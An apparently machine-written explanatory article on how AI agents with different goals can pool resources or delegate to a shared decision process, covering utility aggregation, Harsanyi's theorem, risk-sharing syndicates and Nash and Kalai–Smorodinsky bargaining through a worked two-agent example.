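# Joint objectives when AI agents pool resources or delegate to a shared decision process

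## How agents with different goals come to share one decision process

Two agents with different goals can sometimes each get more of what they want by acting together. They may share computing hardware that neither could afford alone, or let a single process decide for both so that they stop blocking each other's work. In economics and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a piece of software. An agent that brings its own goal into such an arrangement is a member, and whatever chooses for the members is their shared decision process. Because the members' goals differ, they have to settle on a goal for that process to pursue, called the joint objective.

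In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider "principals" (people, companies or states on whose behalf something acts) who are thinking of building or buying one agent to serve them all. They ask how much that agent should prioritise each principal's interests. Each prospective member must first decide whether to join at all. Joining gives a member more capability, but the shared process serves its goal only in part. To weigh the gain against the drawback, the member has to measure both on the same scale, and the theory uses utilities for this.

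### Utilities, policies and the frontier

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) gives the usual conditions for such a function to exist. The agent's preferences must be complete, meaning that it either prefers one of any two outcomes or is indifferent between them, and transitive, meaning that if it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Standard theory assumes that an agent values a lottery at its expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. For example, an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0 is worth as much to the agent as a certain utility of 5.

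Two utility functions u and u′ represent the same preferences over lotteries if and only if u′ = au + b for some constants a > 0 and b, a textbook result restated in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024). An agent that scores three outcomes at 0, 6 and 8 therefore has the same preferences as one that scores them at 100, 160 and 180. Because each agent's scale is arbitrary, preferences alone don't determine whether a payoff of 10 to one agent is larger than a payoff of 8 to another.

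A policy is a rule for acting. In Critch and Russell's formulation, it takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability for each possible next action. The joint policy is the one the shared decision process follows. A joint policy is Pareto-optimal if every alternative that is better for one member is worse for some other member. The frontier is the set of Pareto-optimal combinations of payoffs the members can reach together. A member's outside option, which bargaining theory calls the disagreement point, is what it gets if there is no agreement.

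### Two agents and three projects

Suppose agents A and B share a computing cluster that can run only one project. If they fail to agree, each gets only what it can achieve alone.

| | A's payoff | B's payoff | A's shortfall from its best | B's shortfall from its best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Project 2 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Project 3 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| No agreement | 2 | 1 | – | – |

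A and B may also agree on a lottery between projects. Critch and Russell similarly assume that the agent can pick one of several policies at random at the start and follow it from then on. Each member's expected payoff is then the average over those policies, weighted by their probabilities, so if A and B can reach two payoff pairs, they can also reach every pair on the straight line between the two. On a graph with A's payoff on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, the three projects are the corners of a triangle, and lotteries can reach every other point on its edges and inside it.

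The frontier is the outer edge of that triangle, which runs straight from (10, 0) to (7, 6) and then straight to (0, 8). For each unit A gives up, B gains two units between projects 1 and 2, but only two sevenths of a unit between projects 2 and 3. The triangle's third side, which joins projects 1 and 3, lies inside the frontier except at its ends. A coin flip between those two projects is worth (5, 4), which is worse for both agents than project 2. Every point on the frontier maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities, a result that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi.

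The outside options rule out the two ends of the frontier. Choosing project 1 for certain would give B 0, but B can get 1 by walking away. Choosing project 3 for certain would give A 0, but A can get 2 by walking away. The part of the frontier that both agents can accept runs from (9.5, 1) to about (2, 7.4). They reach the first point by choosing project 1 with probability 5/6 and project 2 otherwise, and the second by choosing project 3 with probability 5/7 and project 2 otherwise. Project 2 is the only project that falls in this range when chosen for certain. Bargaining theory addresses where in the range A and B should end up.

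Dilution is how much worse the joint policy serves a member than an equally capable policy devoted to that member alone. Under project 2, A gets 7, but a policy devoted to A would run project 1 and get it 10, so A's dilution is 3. B gets 6 where it could have had 8, so its dilution is 2. The comparison policy has to be equally capable to keep dilution separate from the benefit of sharing the cluster. Compared with their outside options, which are what they would get without the shared cluster, A and B are each 5 better off.

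A's dilution of 3 and B's of 2 can't be compared directly, because the two utility scales are arbitrary. A comparison that holds under any rescaling is the share each agent receives of what it could have gained over its outside option with the cluster to itself. A receives 5 of a possible 8 units, or 62.5%, and B receives 5 of a possible 7, or about 71%. Sourbut and colleagues use a related measure for a whole group. Their "ideal" welfare is the average payoff if every player could have its best outcome at once, and their "maximal" welfare is the best average the players can actually reach. In their example, two self-driving cars choose between an autobahn, worth 6 to a car that has it to itself, and a beachfront road, worth 2. Two cars on one road get in each other's way, so the best reachable average is 4, while the ideal is 6. For A and B, the ideal is 9 and the maximum is 6.5, and the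 gap of 2.5 is the mean of the two dilutions. Multiplying B's utilities by ten would change this gap but not the percentages, so the gap is meaningful only once the members have agreed on how to compare their scales.

### Pooling, delegating and building a successor

Members can share resources without sharing a plan. *DeepShare* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler that lets them do this on clusters of GPUs, the processors on which developers train AI models. Each tenant of the cluster has a guaranteed quota and runs its own training jobs. When part of a quota is idle, the scheduler lends it to other tenants' "best-effort" jobs, which it can evict when the owner needs the capacity back. For each tenant, the scheduler divides the guaranteed capacity the tenant now holds by its quota or its current guaranteed demand, whichever is smaller. It smooths this ratio over time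 and serves the tenant with the lowest ratio first. Demand above the quota does not count, so a tenant cannot gain priority by asking for more than its quota.

Such lending can recover a considerable amount of wasted capacity. On a university cluster of 219 GPUs with fixed monthly quotas, Wang and colleagues measured average compute utilisation of 19.8% over a week, while short jobs waited a median of 47 minutes to start. In simulations on recorded jobs, DeepShare reached 70.58% utilisation, 29.5% better than the strongest comparable scheduler, and cut average queueing delay by 46%. The comparison with the other scheduler is more reliable than the comparison with the 19.8% figure, which comes from a different set of jobs. The quota works much like an outside option, since a tenant can count on roughly what a fixed partition would have given it. The guarantee is approximate because, on a 16-GPU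 test cluster, the system met its service targets for guaranteed tenants 93% of the time. The tenant risks delay, but its jobs still serve its own goal, and the scheduler needs no information about that goal.

Pooling gets harder when members' plans affect the same thing. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) gives the example of two engineers whose coding agents work in one software repository. One agent is fixing a bug in the login code while the other reorganises the same files, and neither engineer has authority over the other's agent. MPAC is a message protocol for such cases. In its stricter mode, agents must announce what they intend to do before acting, a coordinator looks for overlaps, and the members settle conflicts by agreement, by a rule fixed in advance or by appeal to an arbiter they have accepted. Each agent keeps its own plan until there is a conflict, when someone has to choose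 for both. In a test with three code-reviewing agents, the protocol cut the total time from about 132 seconds to 27, compared with a slow baseline in which the agents took turns under human mediation. The gain came from less waiting, since each agent spent about as long on its own decisions as before.

Delegation makes that the normal state of affairs. The members hand the choice of action to an arbiter, which receives their evaluations or requests and picks one action, or to an ensemble, which averages or votes over the actions that several policies propose. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, study a case that is already common in offices: one assistant, built on a large language model (a system trained on text to produce text), serves several users who want incompatible things. They write its task as choosing the action a that maximises

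w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a),

where Uᵢ is user i's utility and the weight wᵢ says how much that user counts. The assistant may choose only among actions that respect the rules on authority and privacy.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models and found that conflict between users made nearly all of them less accurate at carrying out instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8% and Qwen3.5-397B from 92.4% to 82.0%, while GLM-5.3, the best model overall, lost only three points. In a separate task, scheduling a meeting that suited every required attendee, GLM-5.3 again did best but still failed in about a fifth of cases. Training may partly explain these failures, since the usual chat format has one slot for "the user" and training typically reduces preferences to a single reward. The benchmark fixes the weights in advance (a chief executive's instruction overrides an engineer's, for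 instance), so the failures are errors in applying a compromise that somebody else has made, not dilution. Yang and colleagues leave open whether a model could work out acceptable weights for itself.

Members can go further by building a joint successor, a new agent to which they hand over their resources. Critch and Russell have this arrangement in mind, and give examples of possible future systems: a team of household robots controlled jointly by a family, a security system shared by several companies or nations, or a powerful autonomous AI system that two nations deploy together to avoid a race to build their own. They worry that if the nations cannot agree on a policy for the joint system, both will find separate systems more attractive, and the race will leave each less time to make its own system safe. In their model, the principals choose the entire policy before the agent starts and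 do not intervene afterwards, so much depends on the initial agreement. They acknowledge that real principals would usually keep some control.

Pooling alone isn't enough for A and B, because the cluster takes only one project. They could let an arbiter pick the project and remain separate agents with their own hardware to fall back on. Or they could build an agent C, give it the cluster and everything else they have, and let it choose. Both routes can lead to project 2 with the same dilution. But a member that later regrets the deal still has something like its outside option if it kept its own hardware, and may not if it gave everything to C.

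### Teams with one goal

Many systems called multi-agent involve no compromise of this kind. Qian and colleagues call a session "single-principal" when every agent in it answers to the same person or organisation, as when an orchestrating agent hands subtasks to workers. Disagreements still arise, but the principal can settle them unilaterally.

Dilution disappears when the members' preferences are the same. If B valued the projects exactly as A does, the payoffs would be (10, 10), (7, 7) and (0, 0), the frontier would shrink to the single point (10, 10), and the process that is best for the pair would also be best for each. Sourbut and colleagues prove in general that maximal welfare equals ideal welfare if all the players have identical preferences. They also show that the gap between the two is at most a multiple of the players' distance from perfect agreement, so nearly aligned members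 lose little by compromising.

A team with one goal can still do badly if its members fail to coordinate on the best plan or carry it out poorly. Sourbut and colleagues treat these as problems of capability, separate from problems of alignment. The distinction is useful when a group of AI agents performs badly. Better communication might help a team with one goal, but it cannot get A and B to (10, 8), because no project or lottery gives those payoffs. A common principal does not guarantee a common goal, since agents that have received the same instructions may still pursue different goals.

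### How well language models fit the theory

Everything so far assumes that each member has a utility function. Nobody writes one out for a language model, so researchers have to infer it from the model's choices, if it has one at all. Nothing in the architecture guarantees that those choices satisfy the axioms of rational choice, so *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the axioms as restrictions to test against them.

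The best-known evidence that AI models have coherent preferences comes from Mazeika and colleagues. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, presented each pair in both orders, and fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has an average utility and a variance. The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x), and the value the models placed on lotteries was closer to the expected utility of the outcomes. When questions called for a free-form answer, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time, which is far above chance but far short of a textbook utility maximiser, which would always name it.

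Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that a utility function can be fitted to almost any fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether it predicts new ones. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, by varying one relevant property. A model that chooses version 4 over some fixed alternative should choose version 5 over it at least as often. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these seven-step sequences were free of reversals, and the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, reached 80.1%. The test is strict, since one small dip fails the whole sequence, and a rising curve fitted the choices well on average. But the models could usually tell which version was better, ordering them correctly about 97% of the time when asked to compare them directly. Larger models did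 not consistently do better. With reasoning off, the small, middle and full-size versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3%. Reasoning raised all three scores but lowered GLM-4.5's.

Taken together, the two studies suggest that language models have preferences that lean in a general direction but are unreliable in detail. Long tasks may make them less reliable. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports, for models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, that as a model reasons longer or takes more actions, a larger share of its errors comes from inconsistency between attempts rather than from a steady bias in one direction. The paper measures errors on tasks, not how models rank outcomes, so it does not contradict the gains from reasoning in the GPT-5.4 family. But it suggests that a model may follow a goal less steadily over a long project than its answers to short questions imply.

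The payoffs in the table for A and B would therefore be estimates with errors. An agreement on Project 2 would probably hold despite those errors, since both agents do much better under it than under the outside option. An agreement on a lottery close to (9.5, 1) might not hold, because B is almost indifferent between accepting it and walking away. If B is a language model, rewording the question could be enough to reverse its answer.

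## Adding the members' goals into one weighted objective

If A and B hand the choice of project to a shared process, that process must combine each project's two payoffs into a single score. It could add the payoffs, multiply them, or use only the lower one. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that under a few conditions the score must be a sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by a fixed weight. He was writing about social welfare, but the result applies whether the members are people, firms or machines.

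### What the theorem assumes

The members must maximise expected utility. Besides completeness and transitivity, this requires two more axioms, which *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) sets out. Independence means that if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both leaves the first one better. Continuity means, roughly, that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. Most of the controversy is about Independence.

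The shared process must be an expected-utility maximiser too, with its own utility function. This excludes some natural rules, such as judging each lottery by the lower of the two members' expected payoffs. That rule would score projects 1 and 3 at 0 each but a coin flip between them at 4, whereas an expected-utility maximiser can never value a lottery above its best possible outcome.

Everyone must also attach the same probabilities to the outcomes of each action. Statements of the theorem often leave this implicit by having the members and the process rank the same lotteries. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that the theorem fails for preferences based on subjective probabilities. A later section covers Critch and Russell's account of what replaces fixed weights when members disagree about the facts.

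Finally, the process must respect unanimity. If every member thinks one lottery at least as good as another, the process must rank it at least as high, and strictly higher if some member strictly prefers it. Harsanyi started from a weaker condition, under which the process only has to be indifferent when all the members are. That condition allows perverse objectives. For example, a process that valued projects 1 and 3 at 1 and project 2 at 0 would meet it, but its objective would put negative weights on both A and B. It would choose a coin flip between projects 1 and 3 over project 2, even though both members prefer project 2. Harsanyi acknowledged in a note that ruling out negative weights takes a further postulate, and the stronger unanimity condition rules them out.

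Given these premises, there are positive weights w₁, …, w_N and a constant c such that the joint objective is

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + w_N U_N(x) + c.

The constant has no effect on choices. Yang and colleagues assumed this form for an assistant with several users, and the theorem gives a reason for assuming it. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) also shows that if a decision-maker violates unanimity only slightly, its objective is still close to a weighted sum. This is reassuring about an imperfect shared process, but it helps less when members' own preferences are inconsistent, as those of language models seem to be, because the result still assumes that individuals have well-defined expected utilities.

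### Where the addition comes from

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that uses hardly any mathematics. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each person's utility runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Ann's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's for a strawberry is s. The question is how good it is to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

The process can choose between two coin flips. In the first, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, while tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. In both flips, each of them has an even chance of the better fruit and otherwise gets a coconut. Ann and Bob are therefore indifferent between the flips, and by unanimity the process must be too. If coconuts for both count as 0, the first flip is worth half the value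 of the apple and strawberry together, and the second is worth half the value of Ann's apple alone plus half the value of Bob's strawberry alone. So the value of the pair is the sum of the two separate values.

Each member's weight is the value the process places on that member alone getting a banana rather than a coconut, the two ends of the scale. When Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the choice affects only Ann, so the process must rank the options as she does. If it values a banana for Ann alone at w, it must value an apple for her alone at aw. By the same reasoning, if it values a banana for Bob alone at v, it must value a strawberry for him alone at sv. The total for Ann's apple and Bob's strawberry is aw + sv.

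This argument assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur alongside any outcome for Bob. Harsanyi's 1955 proof relied on the same assumption without stating it, and Oesterheld says in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that the proof contains an error. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the assumption is harmless in ethics, where merely possible situations count. But it is false for the shared cluster, because no project gives A 10 and B 8.

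Later proofs do not need it. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) lists each individual's utilities for all the alternatives as a row of a table, then shows that the planner's row must be a linear combination of the individuals' rows. In this more general setting, the weights may not be unique. Oesterheld points out that if two members have the same utility function, moving any amount of weight from one to the other changes no choices. Weights of 1 and 1 are then equivalent to weights of 3 and −1.

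### Finding weights for a point on the frontier

Critch and Russell's proof is geometric and starts from the policies the members can reach, rather than from a ranking. In the triangle of payoffs that A and B can reach with lotteries, pairs with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and lines further out have higher sums. Maximising the sum means moving the line as far out as it can go while still touching the triangle. A triangle has no dents, so every point on the frontier lies on a line with no part of the triangle beyond it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

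This result depends on allowing lotteries. Suppose project 2 had payoffs of (4, 3) and the members had to pick one project for certain. Project 2 would be Pareto-optimal, since neither of the other projects would be better for both members. But no weights would select it. It would match or beat project 1 only if A's weight were at most half of B's, and project 3 only if A's weight were at least 1.25 times B's. If lotteries are allowed, project 2 is no longer Pareto-optimal, because a coin flip between projects 1 and 3 has expected payoffs of (5, 4), better for both members.

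With the original payoffs, the weighted sums are as follows.

| Weights A:B | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | 30 | 27 | 8 | Project 1 |
| 2:1 | 20 | 20 | 8 | Project 1, project 2 or any lottery between them |
| 1:1 | 10 | 13 | 8 | Project 2 |
| 2:7 | 20 | 56 | 56 | Project 2, project 3 or any lottery between them |
| 1:4 | 10 | 31 | 32 | Project 3 |

Project 2 has the highest weighted sum for any ratio of A's weight to B's between 2:7 and 2:1. That range spans a factor of seven, so A and B could disagree quite a lot about the right weights and still agree on Project 2.

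Critch and Russell state their result as an equivalence for weights of zero or more, but maximizing the weighted objective guarantees Pareto-optimality only if all the weights are positive. If B's weight were zero, a fourth project with payoffs (10, −5) would tie with project 1, so the process could choose it even though project 1 is better for B and no worse for A.

The geometric result has a narrower conclusion than Harsanyi's. It gives weights for one policy at a time, and the process need not have any preferences of its own. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the same weights apply to every comparison the process makes. Suppose the cluster is free twice, the payoffs add up, and the process uses weights of 3:1 on the first occasion and 1:4 on the second. It runs project 1 and then project 3, for a total of (10, 8). With equal weights on both occasions, it would have run project 2 twice, for (14,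 12). Oesterheld makes a similar point about agents who cooperate but each give their own goal extra weight. If each keeps benefits for itself when the other would have gained slightly more from them, both can end up worse off than if they had maximised the same sum.

### When weights leave a tie

Weights of exactly 2:1 don't determine which option the process chooses. Suppose A and B have agreed to flip a coin between projects 1 and 2, which gives them expected payoffs of (8.5, 3). The flip maximizes the weighted objective, but so does running project 1 for certain, which leaves B worse off than walking away. Shifting the weights slightly doesn't help, because the process runs project 1 at any ratio above 2:1 and project 2 at any ratio just below it.

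To get round this, a participant in an online forum discussion about merging AI systems suggested that the members bargain over a probability distribution on weights, draw once from it, and build a joint successor that maximises the sum using the drawn weights. An even chance of weights of 3:1 or 1:1 would give A and B the coin flip they wanted. In the forum example, two players divide a dollar. If both value money linearly, every split gives the same weighted sum at equal weights, while any other weights give one player the whole dollar.

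But an even chance of the weights 3:1 or 1:4 would amount to a coin flip between projects 1 and 3, and both members like that coin flip less than project 2. The result stays on the frontier only if every set of weights in the draw leads to a choice on the same straight edge. A and B could also write the coin flip between projects directly into the agreement, which has the same effect and is easier to check.

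### The choice of units

Equal weights mean nothing until the members have fixed their units. Dividing B's numbers by ten makes the equally weighted sums 10 for project 1, 7.6 for project 2 and 0.8 for project 3, so the process runs project 1. Multiplying B's original numbers by ten makes the sums 10, 67 and 80, so it runs project 3. In each case, adjusting B's weight to cancel the change restores project 2. Oesterheld concludes that dropping the weights only turns the problem of assigning them into one of choosing a scale.

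One common remedy is to rescale each member's utilities so that its worst outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1, but the result depends on which outcomes are on the list. With only the three projects listed, project 2 scores 0.7 + 0.75 = 1.45 and the other two score 1 each, which seems sensible. Oesterheld describes a member who cares mostly about a state that is very rarely attainable. Suppose A assigns a value of 1,000 to an outcome that the cluster can almost never produce. After rescaling, project 1 is worth only 0.01 to A and project 2 only 0.007. Whenever the rare outcome is unavailable, the process would run project 3, which gives A nothing, so A would do better to stay out even though the rule applies the same formula to both members.

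Harsanyi accepted that weighting involves comparing one person's utility with another's. He argued that anyone who accepts his premises must act as if they were making such comparisons, much as a rational gambler must act as if they had assigned probabilities. For A and B, choosing weights sets a rate of exchange between their two utility scales. That rate need not reflect any fact about who benefits more, and the members can set it by bargaining.

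### Fairness and coin flips

Suppose that project 2 drops out and the weights are 4:5. Projects 1 and 3 then both score 40, and so does a coin flip between them. By Independence, the process must be indifferent among all three options. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a short comment on Harsanyi's paper, accepted Independence for individuals but not for society. He argued that a society can reasonably care about how it reaches a decision as well as about the result, so it might prefer the flip, which gives both parties a chance, to handing the prize to one of them.

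Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, replies by including the procedure in the description of the outcome. Losing a fair draw and losing because the process favoured somebody else then count as different outcomes, and B may mind the second more. A weighted sum can then rank the flip higher without violating Independence. People commonly have such preferences, so the reply has some force. But the more detail the description of outcomes includes, the more patterns of choice fit the axioms. The reply also works only if the members care about procedure, and A and B, as described, care only about which project runs.

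A and B have a different reason to want the coin flip. Neither would join if the other's favourite project were certain to run, but both would join for the flip. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989), in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, note that the need for unanimous consent can by itself make randomising desirable. At weights of 4:5, the process could choose the flip to break the tie. At equal weights it would not, because project 1 scores 10 and the flip only 9. Members who need the flip to join would therefore have to write it into the agreement. For agents like A and B, this need seems a stronger case for lotteries than fairness.

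### Whether the sum measures welfare

Harsanyi thought he had given a new argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that his utilities are defined by choices among lotteries, and that nothing in his theorem shows they measure how well off anyone is. Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that if utilities represent what is good for a person, they must put outcomes in the same order as well-being does, but the distances between outcomes may differ.

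Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people each have 5 units of well-being, their total utility is about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has none, total well-being is the same, but total utility is about 3.2. A process that maximised the sum of utilities would therefore choose the equal outcome. This way of choosing is prioritarian, meaning that it gives extra weight to gains for the worse off, and it satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises.

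Harsanyi replied that Sen was prepared to maximise the same weighted sum and was merely refusing to call its terms welfare. Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was right to resist it. On her account, earlier utilitarians had no settled way to say how much better one life was than another, so "well-being" did not refer to a single scale. She therefore sees using choices under risk to fix the scale as a legitimate way to make the theory precise, and the dispute as mostly about words. Sen would answer that people can judge differences in welfare by introspection, without considering gambles. There are other ways to fix the scale. Health economists, for instance, ask how much time in one state of health is as good as a year in a better one.

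Gustafsson and Kowalczyk take a middle position. They grant that the theorem needs an extra premise to yield utilitarianism, but they argue that the theorem still links the joint ranking to the right attitude to risk. If people should be cautious about gambles with their own well-being, the ranking must also favour equal distributions of well-being, whereas if they should be risk-neutral, it must be utilitarian.

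Greaves also concedes that even if utility and well-being matched for each individual, the theorem would still support only a weighted sum. This matters more for a shared decision process than the argument about well-being, because A and B want a process that gets them what they prefer, and utilities that represent their choices among lotteries are enough for that. The argument about well-being still applies to anyone who defends equal weights by saying they maximise the members' total benefit, because the theorem can't show that.

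### Members who share money and risk

So far, each project has had fixed payoffs. But members who earn money together also have to divide it, and they may differ in how much risk they will accept. In *The theory of syndicates*, Wilson (1968) asked when such a group can choose among risky ventures as if it were a single person with one utility function and one set of probabilities. Pratt and Zeckhauser give the example of three oil companies that have a chance to buy a lease. The practical question is whether the companies must agree on how to split the costs and revenues before they can decide whether to buy.

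The simplest case uses the exponential utility function u(x) = −e^(−x/t), where t is the agent's risk tolerance. A higher t means less aversion to risk, and t stays the same however rich the agent is. Suppose member 1 has a tolerance of 10 and member 2 a tolerance of 30, and that they agree on the probabilities. An efficient split of any total z maximises w₁u₁(z₁) + w₂u₂(z₂), where z₁ + z₂ = z. At the best split, an extra dollar must add the same weighted utility whichever member receives it:

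(w₁/10)e^(−z₁/10) = (w₂/30)e^(−z₂/30).

Taking logarithms shows that z₁/10 and z₂/30 differ by a constant. Member 1 therefore receives 25 cents of each additional dollar, and member 2 receives 75 cents. The weights affect only a fixed payment between them. There is no payment when w₂ is three times w₁, and when the weights are equal, member 2 pays member 1 about 8.2 whatever the venture earns. The group chooses among ventures like one agent with a tolerance of 40.

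Pooling can make a venture worthwhile that neither member would take on alone. For member 1 alone, an even chance of winning 60 or losing 20 is as bad as a certain loss of about 13.1, and for member 2 alone it is as bad as a certain loss of about 1.2. For the pair, it is worth a certain gain of about 2.6. If member 1 takes one quarter of the outcome and member 2 takes three quarters, with no fixed payment, member 1 gains the equivalent of about 0.7 and member 2 about 2. Adding a third member with a risk tolerance of 20 would raise the group's tolerance to 60 and change the shares to one sixth for member 1, one half for member 2 and one third for member 3.

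This works for a wider family of utility functions. Pratt and Zeckhauser restate Wilson's result for groups in which each member's tolerance at wealth x is bx + aᵢ, with the same b for everyone. The exponential case has b = 0, and logarithmic utilities have b = 1. In all these groups, members share every risk in constant proportions after fixed side payments, and the ranking of ventures does not depend on the weights. The calculation assumes that members care only about their own money and can't affect the outcome by their own efforts. If members disagree about probabilities, sharing in constant proportions is still enough for the group to act as one person. Wilson claimed that it is also always necessary, which Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) corrected in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*.

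Outside this family, the weights matter even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. If one member has logarithmic utility and another has exponential utility, the first becomes more tolerant of risk as it gets richer and the second does not, so the best way to split an extra dollar depends on how much there is to share. Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that for every such group, from almost any starting position, there is some pair of gambles that the group would reject separately but would accept as a random draw between the two. Each gamble suits a different member, and the draw balances the advantage. A process with fixed weights would never score the draw above the better gamble, so it would take whichever gamble scored higher, even if one member would have vetoed it. The oil companies can therefore decide on the lease first only if their attitudes to risk have the same shape. Otherwise,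 whether the lease is worth buying may depend on how much each company's interests count.

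## Bargaining over how much each member's goal counts

A and B must agree on weights before their shared process can use a weighted sum to decide what to do, and each wants its own weight to be high. Of the agreements that both can accept, A prefers one with payoffs near (9.5, 1) and B prefers one near (2, 7.4). Bargaining theory offers rules for choosing an agreement in between, using only the payoffs the members can reach together and their outside options.

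### Two ways to divide the gains

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed the agreement that maximises the product of the members' gains over their outside options. If a and b are the outside options, the rule maximises

(u_A − a)(u_B − b).

Project 2 gives A and B a gain of 5 each, so the product of their gains is 25. The coin flip between projects 1 and 2 is worth 8.5 to A and 3 to B, which gives gains of 6.5 and 2 and a product of 13. No other point on the frontier reaches 25, so Nash's rule selects project 2.

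The rule of Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, gives each member the same share of its maximum gain, which is the most it could gain while the other did no worse than its outside option. The maximum gain is 9.5 − 2 = 7.5 for A and about 7.43 − 1 = 6.43 for B. Each gets 70% of its maximum gain at the frontier point (7.25, 5.5), which they reach by running project 1 with probability 1/12 and project 2 otherwise.

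Neither rule depends on the units used to measure each member's utility. Multiplying all of B's utilities by ten, including its outside option, multiplies every product by ten, so project 2 still has the largest product. B's gain and its best feasible gain both grow tenfold, so the ratio between them stays at 70%. Adding a constant to all of B's utilities has no effect, because the constant cancels when B's outside option is subtracted. Under the equally weighted sum, the same tenfold rescaling changed the choice to project 3.

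A bargaining solution also implies weights. Nash's solution maximises the product of the members' gains, which has the same effect as maximising a weighted sum in which each member's weight is one divided by its gain at that solution. A and B each gain 5 under project 2, so their weights are equal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery lies on the edge between projects 1 and 2, and it maximises a weighted sum only if the weights are 2:1. Those weights score the two projects equally, so A and B would have to write the lottery's 1/12 chance into their agreement.

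### The axiom on which the rules differ

Nash showed that only his rule meets four conditions. The outcome must be Pareto-optimal, members in identical positions must gain equally, and rescaling a member's utilities must make no difference. The fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the choice to stay the same if an option that nobody chose disappears. Kalai and Smorodinsky replace this fourth condition with a monotonicity condition and show that only one rule meets the new set. Roughly, monotonicity means that if new options let B have more at every level of A's payoff without raising the best that A can get, B must not end up with less.

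The table shows how the two solutions respond to changes in the example.

| Situation | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | (7, 6) | (7.25, 5.5) |
| Project 3 is not available | (7, 6) | (7.63, 4.75) |
| A new project pays (9, 5) | (9, 5) | (7.66, 5.67) |
| A's outside option is 6 instead of 2 | (7.75, 4.5) | (7.99, 4.01) |
| B's outside option is −6 instead of 1 | (7.5, 5) | (7.98, 4.04) |

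Neither rule ever selects project 3, yet removing it lowers B's payoff by 0.75 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, because B's best feasible gain shrinks. Under Nash's rule, B's payoff doesn't change. Adding the new project in the third row lowers B's payoff from 6 to 5 under Nash's rule, because the new project's product of 28 exceeds project 2's 25. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, B gains slightly. Their condition doesn't protect B from every change, though. If project 1 became worth 20 to A, B's payoff under their rule would fall to about 4.4.

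So each rule gives members a reason to tamper with the list of options. Under Nash's rule, B would benefit from not mentioning the new project. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, each member benefits from listing options that are very good for itself, even if nobody expects to use them.

Members that care only about their own payoffs may not care about axioms. But Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, also derived a solution by modelling the negotiation as a game in which each player acts for itself. On that reading, the solution predicts what self-interested bargainers will agree to, whether or not they think it fair.

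### Threats and outside options

Under both rules, a member gets more if it can do better without a deal. An AI member's outside option depends on how much compute it owns, how skilled it is, and what harm it and the other members can do to each other. Suppose A buys enough hardware to raise its outside option from 2 to 6. Nash's solution moves to (7.75, 4.5), reached by running project 1 a quarter of the time. A gains 0.75 and B loses 1.5, although the purchase adds nothing to what the two can achieve together. A will still buy the hardware if paying for it lowers A's utility by less than 0.75.

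Under Nash's rule, A would gain nothing from buying a smaller improvement in its outside option. When the solution lies between projects 1 and 2, A's payoff is (20 + 2a − b)/4, where a and b are the two agents' outside options. With outside options of 2 and 1, this is 5.75, which is less than A gets from project 2, so the solution stays at project 2. It moves only when A's outside option exceeds 4.5, and each further unit of outside option then raises A's payoff by half a unit. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, even a small improvement raises A's payoff. For example, raising its outside option from 2 to 3 increases its payoff from 7.25 to about 7.41.

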